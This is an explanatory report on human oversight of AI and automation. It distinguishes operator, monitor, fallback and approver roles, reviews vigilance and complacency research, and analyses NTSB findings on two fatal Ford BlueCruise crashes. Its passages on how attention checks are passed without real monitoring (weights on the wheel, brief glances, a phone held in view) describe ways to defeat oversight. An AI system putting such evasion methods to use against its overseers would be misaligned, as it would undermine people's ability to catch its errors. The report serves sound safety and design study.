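# Role confusion among operators, monitors and fallbacks in human oversight of AI

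## What operators, monitors and fallbacks each have to do

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce harm. It is a safeguard in cars, hospitals, aircraft and, more recently, office software. The person overseeing the system often also does part of the task by hand and stands by to take over the rest, and these three jobs make different demands.

A software developer spends an afternoon working with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little prompting. The developer writes the payment code by hand, then gives the agent the remaining work and watches its changes appear, ready to stop it if it goes wrong. Later the developer turns to email, and the agent sends an alert when it gets stuck on a failing test.

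While writing the payment code, the developer is an operator, the person who performs the task or a continuous part of it. While watching the agent, the developer is a monitor, who must notice without being prompted when to step in. While handling the email, the developer is a fallback, who doesn't have to watch but must take over when the system asks or stops. Many agents also pause to ask permission for a single step, such as deleting a folder, and whoever answers is an approver.

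| Role | Who acts? | Who must notice trouble? | How soon must the person respond? | What must the person know at that moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person | The person, in the course of the work | Continuously | The current state of the task, which doing it keeps fresh |
| Monitor | The system | The person, without a prompt | Before the error does harm, which may mean at once | What the system is doing, what it should be doing and how to stop it |
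| Fallback | The system, until it asks or stops | The system | Within the time left after the request | How to do the task and where it stands, often learned from a cold start |
| Approver | The system, once it has an answer | The system must see that a question is due; the person must see that the proposal is bad | While the system waits | Enough about one proposed action to judge it |

Monitors and fallbacks look the same to an onlooker because the system does the work while their hands are idle. But a monitor is responsible for noticing trouble, and neglects the job by reading email. A fallback doesn't have that responsibility and may read email until needed, but must then quickly learn what a good monitor would already know.

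*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" here means that an organisation has to designate and train its overseers, so having someone nearby is not enough. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), lists what an effective overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions.

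The framework also separates roles from the people who hold them. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool, and overrides the tool when it errs, both performs the task and oversees it. The developer can also hold more than one role.

### The same duties in driving

Car engineers have divided these duties carefully. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts automated driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who performs the "dynamic driving task". This task covers all the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination.

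At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, within limited conditions. The driver must still watch for objects and events that the system cannot handle, and take over the whole task immediately when necessary. SAE (2021) states on a chart of the levels that "You must constantly supervise these support features". This is a monitor's job, but J3016 calls the person a "driver", the same word it uses for someone steering a car with no automation. A single name therefore covers both the operator and the monitor.

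At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task under limited conditions, such as slow traffic on a freeway. The human becomes a "fallback-ready user", who does not have to supervise the system but must be receptive to a request to take over. SAE International (2021) compares this receptivity to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without monitoring either one. After a request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. Whether that is long enough depends on the person's takeover time, measured from the request to the first deliberate control input.

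The fallback still has a small duty to notice some problems. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the Level 3 user should feel it and take over even if the system issues no request. But the user has no duty to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

Level 4 needs no human fallback for the driving itself, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, without help. In one J3016 example, the user is asleep when the freeway ends. The car may prompt the user to resume driving, but if nobody responds, it brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 extends this to every road and condition that a human driver could manage.

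J3016 assigns levels of driving automation to whichever feature is engaged, not to the car. One person can be a driver, then a fallback-ready user, then a driver again within a single trip, but J3016 never gives them two of these roles at once. A developer using an AI agent has no such rule. The same agent in the same window may need close watching on one task and none on the next, and the screen may not show the change.

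### When the system has to ask

People still help operate driverless cars that have no human fallback. J3016 describes a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant has answered one question, without driving the car or watching the trip.

Phil Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, makes room for such people in a list of six roles. He has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, and he developed the list for autonomous vehicles (AVs) and other physical machines that AI controls. His roles are:

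- the operator, who runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering;
- the supervisor, who watches the automation and intervenes without waiting for a request;
- the decider, who answers specific questions from the system, for instance whether a traffic light is red;
- the incident responder, who deals with open-ended trouble such as a stuck vehicle or the scene of a crash;
- the standby, who stays alert enough to take up another role within a required time;
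- the maintainer, who charges, cleans, inspects and repairs the equipment.

People can perform each role on site or remotely, and one person may hold several. Koopman insists that the roles are unrelated to the SAE levels, because those describe how a feature and a driver share the driving task. A car with a Level 4 feature may still have a human at the wheel during testing, remote staff who respond to its queries and a crew that drives out when it gets stuck.

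His test for telling supervision from decision and approval is who or what is supposed to detect the problem. The job is supervision if the person is supposed to detect it and intervene, and decision or approval if the automation is supposed to detect it and make an explicit request. When the system has no specific proposal and in effect needs someone to work out what to do next, approval has turned into incident response. In the developer's case, a request for permission to install a software package needs an approver, while a report that the build has failed for unknown reasons needs a fallback.

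In this report's terms, Koopman's supervisor is a monitor and his decider is an approver. No single role in his list matches the fallback, who is on standby until called and then becomes an operator or an incident responder. Someone can be good at standby (awake, reachable, quick to answer) and still be poor at recovery.

Koopman and the robotaxi industry disagree about how much the approver's job matters. According to Koopman, the industry's position is that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. J3016 tends to support that position, because it treats the automated system as performing the complete driving task even while a remote human assists it. Koopman replies that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of driving. He seems to be right on the standard's own terms, since J3016 lists recognising and classifying objects among the subtasks of driving. He adds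 that a person whose answer changes what the vehicle does has helped to produce the result, and that there would be no point in asking if the answer could change nothing.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, explains how people end up as monitors and fallbacks even though few designers would consider either job a good use of a person. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support in doing them. The two kinds of work that remain are checking that the automatic system is running correctly and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

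Bainbridge argues that automation makes both of these harder. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades with disuse, so a once-expert operator who has only been monitoring may be a novice again when a failure occurs. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire and keep through use, and a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that operators on manual control might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process as well, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

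Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge also pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet expects the operator to check those decisions. Even an attentive operator cannot verify them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

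She concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone in continuous control could do well, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, apply this argument to AI assistants. They warn that people who leave too much to an assistant may not understand the flow of the work well enough to know where and how to step in.

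Lessons from chemical plants apply imperfectly to software. Bainbridge's first remedy was automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, which rules out an aircraft in flight. A coding agent can usually stop at any point without harm, so its fallback may have an hour to respond, while a driver has seconds. An agent halfway through altering a live customer database is more like the aircraft, because stopping there could do harm.

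### A chain of three probabilities

For a person to rescue a failing system, somebody or something has to notice the failure, the right person has to act on it, and that person has to regain control in time and handle it well. As a formula:

P(rescue) = P(noticed) × P(the right person acts, given noticed) × P(control regained in time and well, given action)

Each term after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication does not assume independence. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor notices 60% of failures, acts on 90% of those, and recovers well in 80% of the cases where it acts. Then P(rescue) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. More than half of the failures get through, although none of the three figures looks alarming alone. The product cannot exceed its smallest term. Flawless recovery would raise P(rescue) only to 0.54, whereas noticing 90% of failures would raise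 it to 0.65.

The conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for successful oversight fit into this chain. Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. These conditions belong to the first term. To intervene, the overseer needs a workable way to do so, along with authority, skill, willingness, an accurate grasp of the situation and coordination with others. These conditions bear on the second and third terms. When Gaube and colleagues mapped a hiring process with two designated overseers, they identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. Both overseers could then notice a problem without either acting on it.

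For a fallback, P(noticed) is the probability that the system detects its own trouble and requests intervention, except when a failure is as obvious as a burst tyre. Making a person a fallback therefore means relying on the system to detect when it has reached its limits. Suppose the developer's team is counting on a monitor, but the developer believes that waiting for alerts is enough. If the agent flags only 10% of its mistakes and the other two terms are unchanged, the chance of rescue falls from 0.43 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.07, even though the agent is no worse and the developer is just as skilled.

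The formula leaves out the harm people do by intervening when the system was right. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce errors and biases, so a good overseer needs more than a high chance of rescue.

### Forms of role confusion

Role confusion is a mismatch between the role a person has on paper and the role they believe they hold, are acting in or are able to fill. J3016 defines only the role on paper, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car ahead still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The repair depends on the cause of the mismatch, since a clearer instruction may correct a false belief about the role but will not restore a lost skill.

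- A monitor believes they are a fallback, or no longer needed at all. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, describes drivers who overrate their car's automation and so fail to see that they must supervise it continuously. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference. The official vocabulary may not help such drivers much, since, as Kim (2026) notes, J3016 addresses technical experts although the media and the public discuss its levels too.
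- A monitor knows the role and drifts out of it, through the vigilance decrement or through complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable.
- A fallback receives the request and cannot meet it. The skill may have faded, the situation may be unfamiliar, or the takeover time may be longer than the time budget, the time available between the request and the moment when control is needed.
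- The system changes mode, the setting that fixes what it does itself and what it leaves to the person, and the person carries on in a role that ended with the previous mode.
- An organisation relies on an approver to catch problems that the system never raises. The approver answers every request with care, and nobody is watching what happens between requests.
- One person holds several roles at once and they compete for attention, as when the developer writes code while monitoring an agent, or monitors several agents together.
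- Two people share a role and each leaves it to the other.
- A person has the responsibility without the means, for instance a monitor who can see the failure but has no authority to stop the system.

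## Why people miss rare failures when they monitor automation

A monitor has to notice failures without being alerted to them. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began studying this task in 1943, after radar operators on Royal Air Force patrols kept missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The operators had long training and strong reasons to try, but they missed more blips the longer they watched.

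Mackworth designed a task that consisted only of watching. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

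*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection in Mackworth's two-hour experiments fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly. Mackworth also tested ways to keep observers alert. Those who had to wait for a telephone call while they watched did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came an hour in and the caller urged them to try harder. Performance did not change for others who were given a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone where the experimenters had told them to expect more signals.

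When people watch for a signal, most of the decline in detection comes before the half hour often quoted as the limit of attention. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted detection rates from 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the decline is rapid, small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* places at least half of the decline in the first 15 minutes. Teichner strongly criticized the data, though. Experimenters commonly averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the curve, and few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

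### Failing to see and declining to report

An observer's detection rate can fall because the observer has become worse at telling bad events from other events, or only because the observer now needs stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every event leaves the observer with an impression of some strength. Bad events leave stronger impressions on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for bad events and other events overlap, so the observer has to pick a cut-off, called the criterion, and report whatever exceeds it.

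Let H be the hit rate, the share of bad events that the observer reports, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of good events that the observer reports as bad. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions. The criterion, c, is zero when the cut-off is midway between them, and it rises as the observer becomes more reluctant to report. Many papers use a related measure, β, where ln β = c × d′.

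Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor's sensitivity is 2 throughout.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 10 | 1.6 | 5 |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
| False alarms, out of 990 | 157 | 23 |

The monitor can tell failures from normal operation equally well in both columns. Misses have tripled because the monitor now wants stronger evidence before reporting a failure. The same change has prevented more than 130 false alarms, so the monitor may feel they are getting better at the job.

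Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement is a loss of sensitivity to signals or a shift to a stricter criterion for reporting them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to two papers published that year. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile these findings. In his account, sensitivity declined only when events came fast and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, whereas the criterion became stricter in every condition. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none.

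Some of those losses may come from the way d′ is calculated. Suppose true sensitivity is 3 and the criterion moves from 1.5 to 2. Hits drop from 50% to 31%. False alarms drop from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 4,300, but in a session with 200 harmless events the experimenter will most likely count zero both times. Because F appears unchanged and H has fallen, the calculated d′ drops by half a point, even though true sensitivity is still 3. Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals. They included the names of other creatures as lures to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

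Klein and Feltmate caution against concluding that sensitivity never declines. They also raise a third possibility, which matters for anyone supervising a machine. The observer may stop attending for a while, by looking away, dozing or thinking about something else. An observer makes no hits and no false alarms during a lapse, so the formulas make it hard to distinguish lapses from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses in place of the earlier evidence of a loss of sensitivity.

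Each case needs a different fix. Better incentives for reporting may loosen a strict criterion, but they won't make a faint signal clearer. Improving the display won't help a person who isn't looking at it.

### Why attention fades during a watch

There are two old, conflicting explanations. Underload theories hold that watching is monotonous, so people get bored and their minds wander. Depletion theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that support each. Making the task more demanding steepened the decline in performance over time in some experiments, while making it more varied or engaging improved performance in others. One compromise is that moderate demands are best. In one study, people's performance held steady at an intermediate load and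 declined at low and high loads, but this result has not always replicated.

Another problem with the depletion theory is that nobody has established what runs out. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that decades of research have not produced an agreed definition of a "cognitive resource". The brain's total energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working or resting, and local blood flow changes by 5% at most. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard for the theory to explain, because detection jumped even though the call gave the observer no rest. A defender could answer that the brain keeps a reserve for short bursts of effort. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss one such proposal, involving glycogen, a stored form of glucose, but they consider the evidence incomplete.

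Cost-benefit theories explain the effect of the telephone call more easily. They hold that people keep weighing, mostly unconsciously, the value of the present task against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. When nothing happens for a long time, watching seems like a poor use of attention. A message from the boss, or a reward, makes it seem worthwhile again for a while. This account seems the most useful for a designer, but probably no single theory covers every case, as Broadbent had concluded by 1971.

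### Rare failures

Rare targets are hard to catch even for someone who has just started looking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered displays, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

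Wolfe's explanation is the multiple-decision model, in which people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and adopt a stricter criterion for what counts as a target, while their sensitivity stays the same. Watchkeeping experiments fit this pattern. In a 1969 study that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in rows of six disks, and the share of rows containing one ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common.

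A stricter criterion is partly a sensible response to rarity. If p is the proportion of events that are bad, an observer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should set the criterion at:

c = (1/d′) × ln [ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

Suppose sensitivity is 2 and 1% of events are bad. If a miss is as serious as a false alarm, the ideal observer sets the criterion c at 2.3 and catches only 10% of the bad events. If a miss is 99 times as serious, c is zero and the observer catches 84%. An organisation that complains about every needless alarm and seldom learns of the misses is pushing its monitors towards the 10% rate.

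Rarity may also account for some of what looks like fatigue. Teichner observed that experimenters usually gave people a short practice session with signals coming much faster than in the real watch. They would then start the watch expecting too many signals and become stricter about what they reported as they learned the true rate. An analysis of 30 studies cited by Klein and Feltmate supports this. Observers at first reported more signals than there were, and their reporting rate then fell towards the actual rate. However, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare.

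So a monitor will tend to catch a smaller share of failures as the automation improves. The system as a whole can still improve. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to an agent whose errors fell tenfold, from 10% of actions to 1%, undetected errors would fall about fivefold, from 1.6% of actions to 0.3%.

### Automation that has earned trust

Mackworth's observers did all the detecting themselves, whereas someone who monitors automation works with a system that is usually right and learns how far to rely on it. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this reliance, with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction that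 the routine missed.

For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups' detection rates differed widely. Participants with the variable routine detected 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for those with a constant one.

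In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very well, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Trust in the routine therefore impaired detection when other work competed for attention. People shifted their attention from a gauge that seemed to be taken care of to tasks that plainly needed them. A developer who writes code while an agent runs in another window is in the same position as the participants in the first experiment.

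Mackworth's observers also had a single task but did not do as well as these people, probably because his pointer skipped and moved on, while a faulty gauge stayed faulty for several seconds. The experiment is limited because its routine, which missed one malfunction in eight, was far less reliable than most automation that people come to trust. The monitors therefore had plenty of chances to learn from its failures.

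Whether infrequent checking counts as complacency depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does, since it would be wasteful to constantly watch something that almost never fails. The 1993 result fairly clearly shows complacency, because participants knew that catching the routine's failures was part of their job, yet they missed two-thirds of them.

### Supervising a car

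Drivers using partial automation (SAE Level 2) act as monitors whenever the system is on. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarises several studies of how well they do this. Greenlee and colleagues asked people in a simulator to press a button whenever a vehicle had stopped dangerously in their lane, and to ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. People who steered for themselves performed steadily. With the automation on, they raised more false alarms as time passed and became worse at telling hazards from non-hazards. If they had only become more reluctant to press the button, false alarms would have fallen, so this looks like a real loss of sensitivity. In a task where drivers respond to a repeated signal, Biondi and colleagues also found that performance declined more steeply over time with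 automation than without it.

Other results from real roads are more reassuring. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Monika Lohani and colleagues (2021) had 71 people drive four production cars on American interstates. Heart rate, heart-rate variability and reaction times to a signal were much the same whether or not the automation was on. But the drivers were new to the technology, and its novelty may have kept them alert. The researchers also compared the two modes overall, so they could have missed a gradual decline in alertness during a drive.

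In an eye-movement study by Morando and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time when the automation was on. Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested whether drivers took in what they saw elsewhere. They gave 27 people a surprise memory test after two ten-minute simulated drives past roadside billboards. With the automation on, people looked at more billboards and recognised more of them afterwards, so they were mentally active, but some of their attention had gone to the billboards.

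It is hard to judge how much of this carries over to long journeys. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated cars. Eighteen used simulators, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Nine measured the response to only one critical event per drive, so they can't show how a driver's reactions change over time. Yet the review cites an analysis of one advanced system on real roads in which drivers had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to four hours at 65 miles an hour.

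Their review also mixes the monitor and fallback roles. It counts SAE Level 3 as partial automation and treats the Level 3 driver as a monitor, although J3016 defines that driver as a fallback. Some of the "critical events" were requests to take over, and others were hazards that the car had failed to detect. The speed of a response to a request shows how well the driver serves as a fallback, so only the hazards the car missed test whether the driver was watching.

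### Where the decrement does not appear

The largest field study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no vigilance decrement. It covered 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women. The experts' cancer detection rate didn't change over as many as 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

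This looks like the stricter criterion from the table above, at a point where it causes few extra misses. The English readers started out so ready to recall women that a higher threshold removed mostly healthy ones. Norwegian readers seem to have had less room to raise their threshold without missing cancers. In a study of 610,104 women in Norway, false positives fell by 19% over the first hundred cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. The two programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

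Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons why reading mammograms differs from watching radar. The image stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and readers set their own pace, choose when to stop and care about the result. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners supports the point about pace. The screeners showed little sign of a decrement when bags came slowly or at a moderate rate, but developed one when bags came fast. The driving results make it hard to accept fully the argument of some critics that the decrement is largely a product of making people sit through a dull experiment.

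Another difference is that a mammogram reader must give a verdict on each case, while a monitor comments only when something seems to warrant it. This makes the reader's job closer to an approver's.

Overseeing an AI agent can resemble watching radar, when the person sees a live stream of actions that take effect as they scroll past. Reviewing a list of finished changes that waits until someone has read it is more like reading a stack of mammograms. So is answering permission prompts, as 1,053 people did in one test of oversight. Where the agent's actions are easy to undo, the evidence on time and pace favours reviewing a list of finished changes, although this won't prevent complacency, since a reader can still skim.

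### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's experiment, half an hour of rest after the first half-hour restored detection completely. Much shorter pauses can also help. Klein and Feltmate describe an early clock experiment in which some people got a 30-second interruption every five minutes. Their detection and reaction speed both declined much less than those of people who worked straight through.

Regulators have acted on this. European airport rules call for baggage screeners to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and English guidance for cervical screening has called for one every 10 to 15 minutes. There is less field evidence for such limits than the rules suggest. In one study, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping when they liked, found the same share of simulated threats as a group limited to 20 minutes. Screeners also reported more engagement when they could decide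 when to stop.

In the English mammogram data, breaks mostly changed how willing readers were to raise an alarm. The recall rate went back up to about 4.7% after a pause of at least 20 minutes and began at 5% after eight hours or more away, but the readers found no more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend that programmes let experts read for as long as they choose, with few interruptions. This seems right for work that people pace themselves, but someone monitoring a live feed can't go back to what they missed during a lapse.

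Rotation lets monitors rest while someone else watches. Two people relieving each other every half-hour would follow the schedule that Mackworth tested, but his result is probably the best case, because his observers watched a clock and had nothing to catch up on after a rest. A monitor who takes over a running agent has to learn what it has done and what its goal is, much as Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process. Shorter turns require more of these handovers, but longer turns keep people watching after their performance has dropped. Even a half-hour turn includes much of the decline, since at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

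Rest also does not address the other two causes. A rested monitor still expects few failures and still remembers that the system is nearly always right. Planting test errors and periodically returning the task to the person target those expectations directly, while driver-monitoring cameras check only where the person is looking.

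## Checking whether a monitor is paying attention

An attention check measures something that usually goes with attention, applies a rule to the measurement, and imposes a consequence on anyone who fails. Nobody can measure attention itself, so a person can often pass the check without doing the job.

| What the check measures | Example of a rule | What follows a failure | How to pass without monitoring |
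|---|---|---|---|
| Force on the steering wheel | No more than 15 seconds without any | Escalating alerts | Rest a hand or hang a weight on the wheel |
| Direction of gaze | No more than 5 seconds away from the road | Alerts, then braking | Glance up briefly, or hold a phone in front of the road |
| Time spent reviewing | A minimum time before the "approve" button works | The approval has to wait | Leave the page open |
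| Answers to planted errors | A minimum share caught | Retraining, and no more reviewing until the person passes a test | Learn what the fakes look like |

Telling people to pay attention does not check whether they do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to double-check AI output, but the tools offer almost nothing to help them do it.

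### How Ford's BlueCruise watches the driver

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so the driver is a monitor whenever it is on, even in hands-free mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigated two fatal crashes in which 2022 Mustang Mach-Es were in that mode. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), explains how BlueCruise checked drivers' attention.

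A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the centre screen or a side window, and only the windshield counts as attentive. If the driver looks anywhere else for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the chime sounds three seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

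The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a glance at the windshield, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for a whole journey without getting an alert. The driver's eyes would be on the road about 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 550 feet between glances.

### The San Antonio crash

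On the night of February 24, 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact. The driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen, and the camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Direction of gaze, in order | Duration |
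|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road, until impact | 0.2 seconds |

The driver spent one second in five looking at the road. Each glance at the road reset the timer, which never got past 1.6 seconds, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

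The system had alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. When the second alert sounded, the car was still nearly 900 feet from the Honda, on a straight, lit road with a clear view. He seems to have looked up, since the alert did not escalate, but then he went back to the screen. The system therefore detected his inattention in time, but a glance was enough to keep the alert from escalating.

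Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any thirty-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the driver's last three glances would have reset it. With a three-second limit, the second alert would also have come at least two seconds earlier. It is less certain that he would have triggered the cumulative warning, because the data do not show whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between the alerts.

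### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. This time the system recorded the Ford driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, her left hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone at about the top of the steering wheel.

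NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same model, in the same posture, and look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as on the windshield every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. Its camera faces the driver from behind the wheel and cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the glass.

Inattention was only one of the causes. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have added to the effect. She was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the stopped vehicles for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, unless the car ahead, which swerved around them, was blocking her view. Ford contributed by letting BlueCruise run without its speed-limiting feature, and drivers could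 set even that feature to allow 20 mph over the limit.

The attention check could not have detected alcohol impairment, because Ford built it to detect only distraction. The car had a separate feature for detecting drowsiness, but it worked by analysing how the person steered, so it was useless whenever the car was steering.

In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level probably above 0.3, which may be why he had stopped. In both crashes, the Fords' emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Ford had also designed the cruise control to ignore, above 65 mph, any vehicle it had never detected moving, because false detections could make the car brake for no reason. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car.

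Ford responded that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", as Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety board, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated BlueCruise. In April, NTSB (2026) formally asked Ford to make its new cars warn drivers when their short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and issue alerts sooner.

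It is hard to say how often the check fails, because there is no reliable count of crashes to compare with the miles driven. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by the autumn of 2026. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month afterwards.

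### Whether reminders change behaviour

Alerts do get drivers to put their hands back on the wheel and look at the road again. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to hold the wheel, and he did so within two seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver was looking at the road three seconds after an alert and 23 seconds before the crash.

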